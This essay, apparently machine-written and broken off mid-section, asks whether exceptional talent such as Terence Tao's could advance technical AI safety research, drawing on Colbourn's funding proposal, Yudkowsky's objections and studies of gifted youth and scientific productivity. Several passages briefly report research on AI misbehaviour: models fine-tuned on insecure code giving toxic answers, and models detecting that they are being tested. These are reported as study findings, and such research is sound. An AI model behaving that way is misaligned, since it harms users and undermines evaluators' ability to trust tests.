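# Why a Gifted Person May or May Not Contribute to Technical AI Safety Research

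## Technical AI safety research and the idea that talent is enough

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Policy work has the same aim but uses laws, standards and agreements. Much of the technical work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The rest is meant to limit the damage from malicious users and from systems that turn out misaligned despite efforts to align them. Many people who worry about AI believe the field would advance quickly if enough brilliant people joined it, but whether it would depends partly on what the work consists of.

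*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides AI safety research into four areas: assessing a system's risks, building reliable and secure systems, controlling them once they are in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. Its current priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and safeguards for models that anyone can download and modify.

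*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, places the daily work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers run experiments on existing models and spend much of their time programming, while theoretical researchers prove theorems or reason about how future systems might behave. The guide also distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set direction, from contributors, who carry the projects out.

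MATS, a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, instead divides people into three types, described in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024). Connectors create new research directions by joining theory to experiment. Iterators run experiments quickly within existing directions. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to do some of it, but contribute most by managing people and projects and by communicating. The distinctions blur as people gain experience.

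### An experiment and a piece of theory

Betley and colleagues ran an experiment that *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises and extends. They took language models that already behaved acceptably and fine-tuned them (trained them a little more) on a small, specialised set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes. Afterwards the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

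Much of the argument depends on the comparison runs. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so extra training on code cannot explain it by itself. Fine-tuning on insecure code also did not produce it when the examples presented the code as educational, so the context in which the assistant supplied the insecure code must matter.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, does more theoretical research. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) studies how to estimate a simple neural network's average output over random inputs when its weights are also random. The ordinary method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the outputs. Getting within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. For a network of fixed depth with $n$ units in each layer, each run takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, so the whole estimate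 takes about $n^2/\varepsilon^2$.

ARC's algorithm works from the network's weights, without running the network. It starts with an approximate probability distribution over the inputs, calculates how each layer would transform it, and tracks the most important ways the result departs from a bell curve. This takes about $n/\varepsilon^2$ operations, fewer than sampling by a factor of $n$, if the permitted error shrinks fast enough as the network widens. On networks with four hidden layers and 256 units per layer, the best versions sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

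The work is relevant to safety because a model might act well on every input its developers try but badly in some rare situation they never sample. A method that predicts behaviour from the weights could in principle find that situation. In ARC's tests, the algorithm sometimes estimated the probability of events a hundred times too rare for sampling to detect, with an error under 30%. But it works only on random networks. Useful networks have been trained, and training creates structure that the algorithm does not track. ARC calls the result part of the "base case" of a much longer argument and expects the next step to be much harder.

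### What counts as a contribution

A method contributes when developers use it. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so a clever safeguard that no company adopts may change nothing. A result can also contribute by giving other researchers something to build on. *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, for example, builds on an experiment by Betley and colleagues. That experiment also revealed a risk that gives anyone who fine-tunes a model for a narrow job a reason to check how it behaves outside that job.

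Showing that a research direction fails is also a contribution. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he adds that if the central bet is wrong, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He regards the agenda as a backup in case present methods stop working on much more capable systems, and he puts the chance of that at 20–30%. If the agenda clearly failed, others looking for a backup would at least know to search elsewhere.

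Papers and citations record all this poorly. Much of the field's output never becomes a paper. To survey one year of work, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* had to cover Twitter and the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, as well as preprints. MATS found that the leading AI companies have separate teams that turn safety ideas into working products. These teams have to cut harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or factual accuracy. An engineer who does this well may determine whether a method reaches any users without publishing anything.

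Citations are also a weak measure because they track attention. A mistaken result can attract plenty of it, and a report that an approach does not work may attract none. Researchers may withhold a finding because it would help someone build a more dangerous system. They also disagree about which work helps at all. 80,000 Hours warns newcomers that, whatever they choose, some people in the field will probably think it useless, and that critics consider some approaches harmful. Studies of scientists in general still rely on papers, citations, patents and prizes, because these can be counted across thousands of careers. Their findings about talent are therefore only indirect evidence about useful contribution.

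### The proposal to hire Terence Tao

The purest expression of the belief in talent is a proposal to pay the most intelligent people alive whatever it takes to get them working on alignment. It has circulated on internet forums since at least 2014. The usual example is Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. His name mostly stands for a class of people. Supporters hope to recruit what MATS calls connectors, since they aren't proposing to pay Fields medallists millions to work through a backlog of experiments.

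Greg Colbourn wrote the most detailed version between November 2021 and November 2022 and published it in March 2023. *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Colbourn, 2023) suggested $5 million for a year's work as a starting figure. Contracts could be as short as three months and payments as high as $1 billion. Employers could also receive money, such as $5 million for UCLA alongside $10 million for Tao.

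Colbourn's candidates included Fields medallists, Nobel laureates, champion programmers such as Gennady Korotkevich, the highest-paid engineers, and people with extremely high scores on standardised tests. He knew any such list was open to dispute, so he offered a more general rule. The fellowship would invite the "dream team" chosen by a panel of leading alignment researchers, excluding anyone likely to work on the problem anyway. Invitees would begin with a two-week retreat, with one week of reading and one of discussion with researchers. Those who showed real interest would get a longer sabbatical, working mostly from wherever they liked.

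Colbourn's calculations rested on the idea that a lone genius could matter far more in alignment than in climate policy. He reasoned that a clean energy breakthrough would still need an enormous number of people to build and install it, while an alignment breakthrough might need only a proof that a small group accepts and one developer puts into practice. He also thought that newcomers could enter the field quickly because it was young and had no settled theories. A week with the core readings might be enough, and a fresh perspective could be an advantage. He expected fellows to need little supervision because they would be cleverer than their supervisors.

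This argument is coherent, but it depends heavily on the assumptions that the field lacks an idea and that a very able newcomer could recognise it. A lone genius can contribute much less when the work is adapting a safeguard to a company's product or repeating an experiment across many models.

Most of Colbourn's document answers objections. He responded to the objection that such people do not care about money by saying that few of them have had a chance to think about what $100 million could do for their own causes, such as scholarships or a mathematics institute. He noted that Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists, but conceded that all four continued with work close to their earlier research. He also cited the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had agreed to work on alignment at OpenAI after a serious offer.

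Colbourn took more seriously the worry that past achievement is a weak guide. Luck and reputation inflate a record, and excellence in one field may not carry over to another. Michael Jordan, for example, never became a top baseball player. Colbourn answered that a funder still has to bet on someone, and that people who have done great things are a better bet than people who have not. That is true if the alternative is a random stranger, but less obvious if it is a promising student who already knows the field. He mentioned funding such students but set the option aside because other organisations were already pursuing it.

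Two of the risks Colbourn accepted are harder to dismiss. Some fellows might use what they learned to make AI more powerful without making it safer. Others might produce impressive research that misses the point but that everyone else feels obliged to read. He proposed vetting and an early research plan as partial remedies, and said the urgency justified tolerating a lot of "fake" research.

No organisation took the idea up. Colbourn reported that he had tried many private contacts before publishing and had found nobody willing to run it. In a later comment he said that people at the main funders knew of the proposal but were not keen enough to attempt a pilot, even of the two-week retreat. He guessed that fear of the downsides was part of the reason. By then he thought a worldwide halt to the development of general AI was more urgent. The lack of takers is evidence about funders' interest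 more than about what the fellows would have achieved. Tao joined a UCLA team with a three-year, $5 million grant from DARPA, the US defence research agency. The team is building AI tools for mathematics, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI* (2026).

### Yudkowsky's reply

The best-known objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who by 2022 had spent about two decades arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone. In June of that year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *AGI Ruin*, his list of 43 reasons for pessimism. In point 40, he writes that one cannot pay $5 million each to "legible geniuses from other fields" and expect great alignment work. This short passage combines several claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

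One doubt about whether talent is enough concerns feedback. A feedback loop is the process by which a researcher learns whether a piece of work was right, and it is tight when the answer comes quickly and clearly. Mathematicians can check a proof, and programmers can run the program. Yudkowsky argues that people who excel under those conditions may not do equally well without them. He thinks alignment lacks them because the failures that matter most would appear in systems powerful enough that a mistake could be fatal, which leaves no second attempt to learn from. Parts of the field do offer quick checks. ARC, for example, can compare its estimates with sampling on the same day. But nobody can check as quickly whether success on random networks will lead to a method for the systems that worry people.

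Yudkowsky also argues that eminent people became eminent by choosing fields in which others could see their talent, even if humanity needed them elsewhere. This suggests that fame selects for a taste for problems where success is visible. A person with that taste, however able, might drift towards the part of alignment that looks most tractable and miss the important part. He adds that few people have whatever mental equipment alignment requires, so any given genius probably lacks it.

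Gifted newcomers may also lack knowledge of the problem. They "probably do not know where the real difficulties are", in Yudkowsky's words, and so cannot tell good work from bad. This seems the easiest obstacle to remove, since people can read and ask questions, and Colbourn thought a week of reading might be enough. Yudkowsky doubts that reading is enough for the deepest work, because the ability he values is noticing a fatal flaw before anyone has pointed it out, and he admits he does not know how to teach it.

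Yudkowsky's last claim is that funders cannot tell good alignment work from bad either, unless he evaluates everything for them, which he lacks the stamina to do. Without such a judge, they could not choose the right fellows or notice when a project had gone wrong. This would remain a problem even if every fellow were perfectly suited to the work. Yudkowsky also says, two points earlier in the list, that the field as a whole has no means of recognising real progress, so Colbourn's panel of experts, drawn from that field, would have the same problem. A reader of *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a similar proposal aimed at leading AI researchers, thought the likely result would be a thousand researchers who each had reasons to think they had solved alignment, with no agreed way to settle the matter.

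Point 40 is less absolute than its most quoted sentence. Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people have a better chance of making core contributions than a random person does, especially if they are in their twenties, genuinely interested and well read. He would have somewhat more hope, though not much, in a scheme that separated two kinds of payment: large sums, credibly promised in advance but paid afterwards, to anyone who produced good work, and upfront payments to people who someone predicts might produce it later. Paying afterwards removes the need to predict who will succeed, but it still requires a judge who can recognise success, which he says the field lacks.

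Yudkowsky offers no data for any of this. Colbourn responded that claims this important should be tested, and on that point Colbourn is right.

### Having ideas and checking them

Simon Skade sharpened the disagreement in April 2025 with a forum question, *What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?*, which distinguishes two clusters of ability. The first is roughly what intelligence tests measure, such as working memory, speed and pattern recognition, and it gives a person "suggestive power", the capacity to generate candidate ideas. The second is the ability to build a deep and consistent picture of the world over years and to notice when something small does not fit, which makes a person a good verifier, able to tell which ideas are right. Skade offers Tao and John von Neumann as extreme cases of the first and Albert Einstein as an extreme case of the second.

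To see why the difference matters, suppose that one idea in a hundred is sound, and that a researcher accepts 90% of sound ideas but also 20% of unsound ones. From 1,000 ideas, the researcher keeps 9 sound ones and 198 unsound ones, so only about 4% of the ideas kept are sound. A colleague with ten times as many ideas and the same judgement keeps ten times as many sound ones, but also ten times as many unsound ones, so the share stays at 4%. If the first researcher instead accepted only 2% of unsound ideas, the share would rise to about 31%. Extra ideas are still useful when somebody else can sort them, but by Yudkowsky's account the field as a whole cannot, and he does not have the stamina to do it for everyone.

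Skade presents the two clusters as a rough guess, and one respondent objected that judgement also shapes which ideas come to mind. The question covers only the case where alignment is very hard and probably requires a new way of building AI. When a quick experiment can show whether an idea works, researchers can rely less on their own judgement to evaluate it.

Within the hard case, Skade imagines the most favourable version of the proposal, in which a motivated, trustworthy 20-year-old Tao studies the existing literature and has Yudkowsky among his mentors. Skade thinks that whether this person would make far more progress than anyone has so far depends on how much of the checking ability is innate and how much can be learned. He guesses that techniques for learning it probably exist and would most help people with very high test-type intelligence, but he does not know how far out of reach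 they are.

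## What measured ability predicts about research output

Psychologists and economists have followed thousands of people who did extremely well on a test or in a competition as teenagers, and counted their later papers, citations, patents and prizes. These studies show that how well a high score predicts a research career depends heavily on who is compared with whom. They cannot settle whether Terence Tao would make progress on alignment.

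### Differences within the top 1%

Much of the evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), an American project that Julian Stanley founded to find children with exceptional potential in science and mathematics. It had produced more than 400 papers by 2016 (Nature, 2016). Stanley's team gave children of 12 or 13 the SAT, a college entrance exam that Americans normally take at about 17. The top 1% runs from an IQ of about 137 to beyond 200, more than a third of the whole range, but ordinary school tests cannot distinguish among these children because they all score near the maximum. A harder exam taken early spreads out their scores.

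*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) examines whether ability still matters among people with the same level of education. The researchers followed, for more than 25 years, 1,586 people in the top 1% who had taken the mathematics part of the SAT by age 13. Among participants with the same highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate), those with higher childhood scores were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication.

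This rules out the explanation that high scorers publish more only because more of them earn doctorates, but other explanations remain. Among people with doctorates, a high score at 12 may have helped some get into better universities. Stanley wanted to develop the children's talent as well as study it, so the scores may partly predict how much encouragement a child received. Publishing one paper in 25 years is also a low bar, and people who are more likely to meet it do not necessarily make more major discoveries.

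Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* uses SMPY data to argue against the popular idea that the benefits of intelligence level off at some point, most often an IQ of 120. If they did, a funder who could hire any competent graduate student would gain nothing from Tao's extra intelligence. The article cites a graph from a review by Kimberley Ferriman Robertson, Stijn Smeets, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow. Everyone in the graph was in the top 1% for mathematical ability at 13, far above the supposed threshold, and the more able among them still achieved more.

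A threshold can appear in data where none exists. If a test is too easy, everyone above a certain level gets the same score, and the results cannot show that the best of them do better later. An outcome that is too easy to achieve has the same effect. Most people in the top 1% can finish a bachelor's degree, so patents are a better measure of the differences between them than degrees are. The follow-up also has to be long, since few people have patented anything by 23.

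*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, by Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, studied a more extreme group, 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% before age 13. It compared them with 586 students attending top-ranked American graduate programmes in mathematics, engineering and the physical sciences in 1992. By their mid-30s, the two groups were about equally successful, for example in getting tenure-track jobs at leading universities.

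The children's later success is impressive because they had shown only that they could answer hard questions on one exam at age 12, while the graduate students had already shown interest and persistence in science. But the comparison also suggests that a funder choosing among adults may learn as much from a good academic record as from a very high childhood score.

### Olympiad scores and careers in mathematics

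The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, using databases of doctorates and of mathematical papers and citations up to 2015. They used the score as a measure of teenage problem-solving capacity and did not try to separate natural ability from practice.

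The average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11. After adjusting for country and year, Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point was associated with a 1-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more papers and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easier ones. All of these teenagers had qualified for a national team, so the relationship continues far into the top end of the distribution.

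The gap was largest for the rarest achievements. Among people with doctorates in mathematics, Olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten best departments.

Only about 0.2% of the contestants, or roughly nine people, won a Fields Medal. Even if all nine were among the 145 gold medallists who earned doctorates in mathematics, about 94% of that group did not win one. Roughly six in ten gold medallists never earned a doctorate in mathematics, so a gold medal at 17 does not make it likely that a person will become a research mathematician. Some of those without the doctorate presumably did valuable work elsewhere.

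Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants with the same score from richer and poorer countries. Those from poorer countries produced less research, and the poorer the country, the larger the gap.

| Income group of the contestant's country | Chance of a mathematics doctorate | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-middle | 4 points lower | 8% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Lower-middle | 10 points lower | 18% fewer | 27% fewer |
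| Low | 15 points lower | 29% fewer | 43% fewer |

All the gaps are relative to contestants from high-income countries, 26% of whom earned a doctorate in mathematics. The paper gives the low-income gaps as 34% for papers and 56% for citations. Those figures are differences in logarithms, which exaggerate large percentage gaps, so the table shows them as ordinary percentages. The conversion is approximate because Agarwal and Gaule added one to every count to include people who had published nothing.

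The same equation includes both score and country, so the difference associated with country can be expressed in points. Coming from a low-income country was associated with as large a reduction in papers and citations as scoring 12 or 13 points lower. For doctorates, the equivalent was about 14 points. Each of these differences is more than one standard deviation in score among some of the best young mathematicians in the world.

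In this study, small differences in teenage ability predicted large differences in output, even among exceptional people. But a person's surroundings seem to matter about as much, so a funder who found talented people without giving them somewhere good to work could lose much of the benefit.

The country gap may have other causes. Students in poorer countries might train harder for the contest, so that the same score reflects less ability, or they might enter mainly to get into a good university. But Agarwal and Gaule point out that richer countries probably have better training camps, which would make the same score from a poorer country reflect more ability. They found no sign that medallists from low-income and lower-middle-income countries had moved into other academic fields or visible industry jobs instead. However, they could not identify the cause of the gap, and they do not rule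 out that some of these medallists did something useful outside research.

Part of the apparent effect of ability on research output may also come from the prize itself. Agarwal and Gaule raise the possibility that a high score gives students confidence or gets them into better schools, which leads to further success.

High-income countries had about 15% of the world's population but 64% of the gold medallists. Many people with similar potential probably never reached the contest, so a funder who recruits from lists of medallists will not find them.

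### Range restriction and job performance

Ability can matter for research output even when the cleverest members of a strong research group are not the most productive. The members have already been selected for ability, which weakens the correlation between ability and output within the group. This effect is called range restriction, and it may lead someone who works in such a group to underestimate how much ability matters.

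Suppose ability contributes 1 unit of variance to research output, and everything else, such as motivation, luck and supervision, contributes 3. Ability then accounts for a quarter of the variance. The correlation between ability and output is the square root of that share, or $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$.

Now suppose that an employer hires only people in the top half for ability. This cuts the standard deviation of ability from 1 to 0.60 (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*). The variance of ability falls to 0.36, while the other factors vary as much as before, so the correlation among the people hired is $\sqrt{0.36/3.36}$, or about 0.33. If the employer hires only from the top 1%, the standard deviation falls to about 0.31 and the correlation to about 0.18.

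An extra point of ability adds the same amount to output in all three groups. But people in the last group differ so little in ability that other factors account for most of the differences in their output. Anyone who studied only that group could easily miss the relationship. Kell and Wai's *Right-Tail Range Restriction* describes how some researchers made this mistake, concluding from the lack of a strong correlation between ability and skilled performance that ability plays no role in expertise.

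Psychologists who study hiring disagree about how to correct for this. For years the standard estimate of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier analysts had corrected too much. Those analysts had based their corrections mostly on studies in which employers used the ability test itself to choose staff. But about 80% of the studies they corrected had tested existing employees, most of whom had probably been hired in some other way, such as through an interview.

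Hiring by interview narrows the range of ability much less. If the correlation between interview results and ability is 0.5 or lower, and the employer takes more than a tenth of the applicants, the standard deviation of ability stays at 0.90 or above, so the right correction is usually small. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives revised estimates of 0.31 for ability tests, 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, and 0.42 for structured interviews (in which every candidate faces a planned set of questions).

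*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) gives an even lower estimate. It combines 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and finds a correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after.

*A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (Ones and Viswesvaran, 2023) argues that the revision went too far. Most of the studies behind the figure of 0.31 came from the US Employment Service, whose manual reports how much scores varied in each sample. Ones and Viswesvaran say these records show real range restriction among current employees, which Sackett and colleagues assumed without checking was negligible. An earlier analysis of the records put the standard deviation of scores at 0.67 of its unrestricted value. If that is correct, the standard formula raises 0.31 to about 0.44. Ones and Viswesvaran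 also suspect that studies since 2000 are a biased sample, because by then the value of ability tests seemed settled and a contrary result was more interesting to publish.

The dispute matters less to a funder than to the psychologists. If ability and performance both follow bell curves, someone in the top half for ability has about a 67% chance of being in the top half for performance if the correlation is 0.51, 60% if it is 0.31 and 57% if it is 0.22. In all three cases the test is useful but will often be wrong about an individual. None of these figures is specific to research jobs, and they are correlations with overall job performance, which for most employees has little to do with discovery.

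### Top performers at different ages

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, a review published in *Science* in December 2025, Güllich, Barth and colleagues combined 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic athletes, chess players and composers. They concluded that the best young performers and the best adult performers are mostly different people, which seemed to undermine the search for young geniuses.

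The most thorough evidence comes from sport. Of athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82% never did so as adults, and 72% of those who competed internationally as adults had not done so as juniors. From these two figures, Güllich and colleagues in effect divided the number of athletes in both groups by the number in at least one. The overlap is about 12 or 13%, so "nearly 90%" of the athletes were in only one group. The researchers got similar results for the world's top ten chess players and for top students.

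The same review reports that junior internationals were 49 times as likely as other young athletes to become senior internationals. This is compatible with the percentages above because more than 99% of young athletes never reach the junior international level, so even a tiny success rate among them produces most of the adult stars. Alex Dimakis, in a post carried by Bubbles, accused the paper of a base-rate fallacy, though he acknowledged that it mentions the higher odds for junior internationals.

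Suppose, as an invented example, that a research field has 1,000 young researchers and that 100 of them stand out early. Ten of those 100 later do major work (10%), as do 18 of the other 900 (2%). So 18 of the 28 people who do major work did not stand out early. By the formula in the review, the overlap is 10 out of 118, so 92% of the people in the two groups are "different". A funder with money for 100 people should still choose those who stood out early, because they are five times as likely to do major work.

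The groups' different sizes also limit how much they can overlap. In one comparison, Güllich and colleagues found that the top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of earners in their mid-30s were 99% different people. Even if every child in the top 1% had become a top earner, the figure would have been 80%, because the group of top earners is five times as large. Similarly, in the chess comparison, 77 children appeared in the under-14 top ten over six years, but only 26 players appeared in the adult top ten over nine years. Most of the children therefore could not have reached the adult top ten, however good they were.

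Güllich and colleagues also claim that, among people who reach the highest levels, the very best performed worse when young than those just below them. This claim would matter more than their first if it held. They compared 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who did not win, and the laureates' work had less citation impact early on. Chess players who reached the world's top three peaked 48 rating points above those who reached only fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points below them at age 14. Güllich and colleagues reject range restriction as the explanation because it can shrink a positive relationship but should not make it negative.

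Critics replied that another kind of selection can do that. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes Michel Nivard, who wrote that early and adult performance can be positively related in the population but negatively related among the elite. The invented field of 1,000 researchers shows how. Suppose that someone studies only the 118 people who either stood out early or did major work later. In that sample, 10% of the early stars did major work, compared with 100% of the others, who could only get into the sample by doing it. Early promise therefore looks like a handicap, although in the whole field early stars were five times as likely as others to do major work.

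Something similar could happen with Nobel nominees. A scientist with famous early papers may get a nomination on reputation, while one who started slowly may need a prizeworthy discovery to get one. Among nominees, slow starters would then win more often than fast starters, even if a fast start helps scientists in general. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint, used simulations and data from chess and athletics to show that selection alone can weaken or reverse the apparent effect of an early advantage. The result depended strongly on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite.

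Selection explains the chess result less easily, because players reach the adult top ten through their adult results. In the simplest statistical model, choosing people by adult performance does not reverse the relationship between early and adult performance. But the chess comparison involves only 24 players, few enough for chance to matter, so the negative relationship is weak evidence for preferring slow starters.

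It is even weaker as evidence about ability, because for scientists Güllich and colleagues measured early citations, scholarships and the age at which a person became a full professor. Someone very able can do badly on all of these, perhaps because they changed fields or chose a problem that took ten years. The review found that Nobel laureates had more experience outside their own discipline than winners of national awards, by a little over half a standard deviation. Early specialists may look better at 25 because they have had longer to learn one thing. That is a reason not to judge young scientists only by how fast they publish, though the critics' objection applies here too, since the comparison is between selected groups.

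### Whether high ability makes major work likely

High ability can multiply a person's chance of doing major work and still leave that chance low. Suppose the correlation between ability and research output is 0.5, near the top of the range that the hiring researchers dispute, and the two follow a joint bell curve. A person in the top 1% for ability then has about a 13% chance of being in the top 1% for output, which is 13 times a random person's chance. With a correlation of 0.3, the chance falls to between 5% and 6%.

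In the same model, with a correlation of 0.5, people in the bottom quarter of the top 1% for ability have about a 9% chance of reaching the top 1% for output, and people in the top quarter have about a 19% chance. Greater ability therefore still helps within the top 1%, contrary to the threshold hypothesis, but about four out of five people in that top quarter fall short. Real careers may not follow a bell curve. For example, success could depend on several qualities multiplied together, so that a serious weakness in one would cancel out a great strength in another.

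None of these studies measured AI safety research, and how well they apply probably varies with the work. The Olympiad results are most relevant to theoretical projects such as ARC's, where researchers have to prove things. But unlike research problems, contest problems have known solutions, and contestants must find them in a few hours without books or collaborators. Agarwal and Gaule note that research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses, which the contest does not test. For engineers who adapt safeguards to a company's products, the studies of job performance may be a better guide, and their results support testing candidates on something close to the job itself.

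All of these studies also looked at work where someone could tell who had succeeded. Referees checked the mathematicians' proofs, patent offices examined the inventions, and employers assessed their staff. If Yudkowsky is right, nobody can reliably do this for the hardest alignment problems.

This matters for Colbourn's proposal to hire a group. If 20 people each have an independent 13% chance of major work, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 94%. With a 5.5% chance each, it is about 68%. A group can therefore be worth funding even if each member is unlikely to succeed. But the calculation fails if the same obstacle stops everyone. Twenty brilliant people may achieve no more than one person would if they all misunderstand the problem in the same way, or if nobody can distinguish their one good idea from the bad ones.

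## Why one exceptional skill may not be enough

Scientific output is far more lopsided than test scores, which roughly follow a bell curve. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and the contributions of physicists. As Coile (1977) explains in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, the number of people with $n$ contributions was about $1/n^2$ of the number with one, and about 60% of contributors made only one. If this pattern, now known as Lotka's law, held exactly and nobody wrote more than 100 papers, about 6% of authors would have ten or more, and they would have written about 45% of all papers.

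Small differences between people can produce this much inequality if output depends on several skills multiplied together.

### Shockley's eight requirements

William Shockley, a physicist who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the transistor, proposed such a model in 1957. To publish a paper, he reasoned, a scientist must be able to do eight things:

1. think of a good problem
2. work on it effectively
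3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
6. make good use of criticism
7. find the determination to submit the paper
8. persist with any changes the journal wants

Shockley treated a scientist's output as the product of these eight factors:

$$\text{output} = F_1 \times F_2 \times \cdots \times F_8$$

If output is the product of several factors, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. A sum of several independent quantities of similar size tends towards a bell curve, so the logarithm of output should follow one. Output then has a lognormal distribution, in which most people produce little and a few produce far more.

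A scientist who is 50% better than an ordinary one on all eight factors produces $1.5^8$, or about 26, times as much. If being 50% better on one factor puts a person one standard deviation above the median, and the factors are independent, then only about one scientist in 430 is that productive, the most productive tenth write about 45% of the papers, and the less productive half write about 13%.

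Under the same assumptions, a person who just reaches the top 1% on one factor and is ordinary on the rest produces only 2.6 times as much as the typical scientist. Reaching the top 1% for output requires producing 14 times as much.

Weaknesses can cancel out even a great strength. A scientist might be ten times better than an ordinary one at solving problems, but half as good at choosing them, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and using criticism. If these factors multiply, the scientist's output is $10 \times 0.5^4 = 0.625$ times the ordinary scientist's. With only three of those weaknesses, it would be 1.25 times. If any factor is zero, perhaps because the scientist never finishes anything, the output is zero.

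The same weakness also reduces a gifted person's output more. If one factor is halved, an ordinary scientist who would have written one paper loses half a paper, while someone who would have written ten in the same time loses five. Helping a brilliant person overcome a weakness can therefore be worth more than giving the same help to someone else.

Olympiad scores mainly reflect the second requirement, not the research taste needed to choose a good problem. If the eight factors are independent and their logarithms have equal variance, each accounts for an eighth of the variance in the logarithm of output. The correlation between the logarithm of any one factor and the logarithm of output is then $\sqrt{1/8}$, or about 0.35. A person in the top 1% for that factor has about a 7% chance of being in the top 1% for output.

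Shockley's list describes what it takes to publish in a journal. An engineer who wants a company to adopt a safeguard could skip the last two requirements, but would have to persuade the company and make the safeguard work in its product. The number of factors and the figure of 0.35 would change, but a serious weakness could still waste the person's other skills.

### Related skills, collaborators and weak steps

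Shockley's factors are probably not independent. Someone who reasons well may also be better at spotting a worthwhile result and writing a clear argument. If every pair of factors had a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between one factor and the logarithm of output would rise from 0.35 to 0.62. About one scientist in 18 would then reach the 26-fold output that only one in 430 would reach if the factors were independent. That would make the case for hiring on ability alone much stronger.

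Selection can make the correlation negative, as it may have among the Nobel nominees. If an employer hires people for their overall record, its most brilliant staff may tend to be worse writers. If every pair of factors had a correlation of −0.1, the figure of 0.35 would fall to 0.19.

Collaborators can also supply missing skills. If an ordinary colleague took over the problem-solver's four weak areas, the pair could in principle produce ten papers in the time an ordinary scientist takes to write one. Working separately, they would produce about 1.6 papers in that time. The real gain would be smaller, because the colleague has limited time and some skills are hard to hand over. For example, a colleague who doesn't fully understand the research can edit a draft but can't judge whether a strange result matters. A mentor may be able to supply that judgement.

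In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer published a harsher model of production called the O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure led to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on gwern.net, connects it to Shockley's model. Like Shockley, Kremer multiplied the quality of many tasks, but he measured quality as the share of a product's potential value that survives each task. No score can exceed 1, so even doing one task perfectly can't make up for doing another badly.

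For example, if a project has eight steps and the team does seven of them at 0.99 and one at 0.5, the project keeps about 47% of its potential value. Making one of the good steps perfect raises that figure by less than half a percentage point. Improving the weak step to 0.99 raises it to 92%.

Extraordinary ability can compensate for more weaknesses in some kinds of research than in others. Some research resembles Kremer's model, in which failure at one step can ruin the whole product. If the questions used to test an AI system have leaked into its training data, even a brilliant analysis of the results cannot make the experiment valid. But a correct proof of an important theorem is valuable even if it is badly written, because other mathematicians will take the trouble to decipher it.

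Unequal output does not prove that either model is right, because success can also attract the money and attention that lead to further success. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) cites a study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt of people who had narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant. The winners later accumulated more than twice as much funding, even though the two groups' applications had been nearly equal.

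### Luck and the Q model

Shockley modeled how many papers a person produces. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), studied how much impact each paper has. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years, and they measured a paper's impact by its citations in its first ten years.

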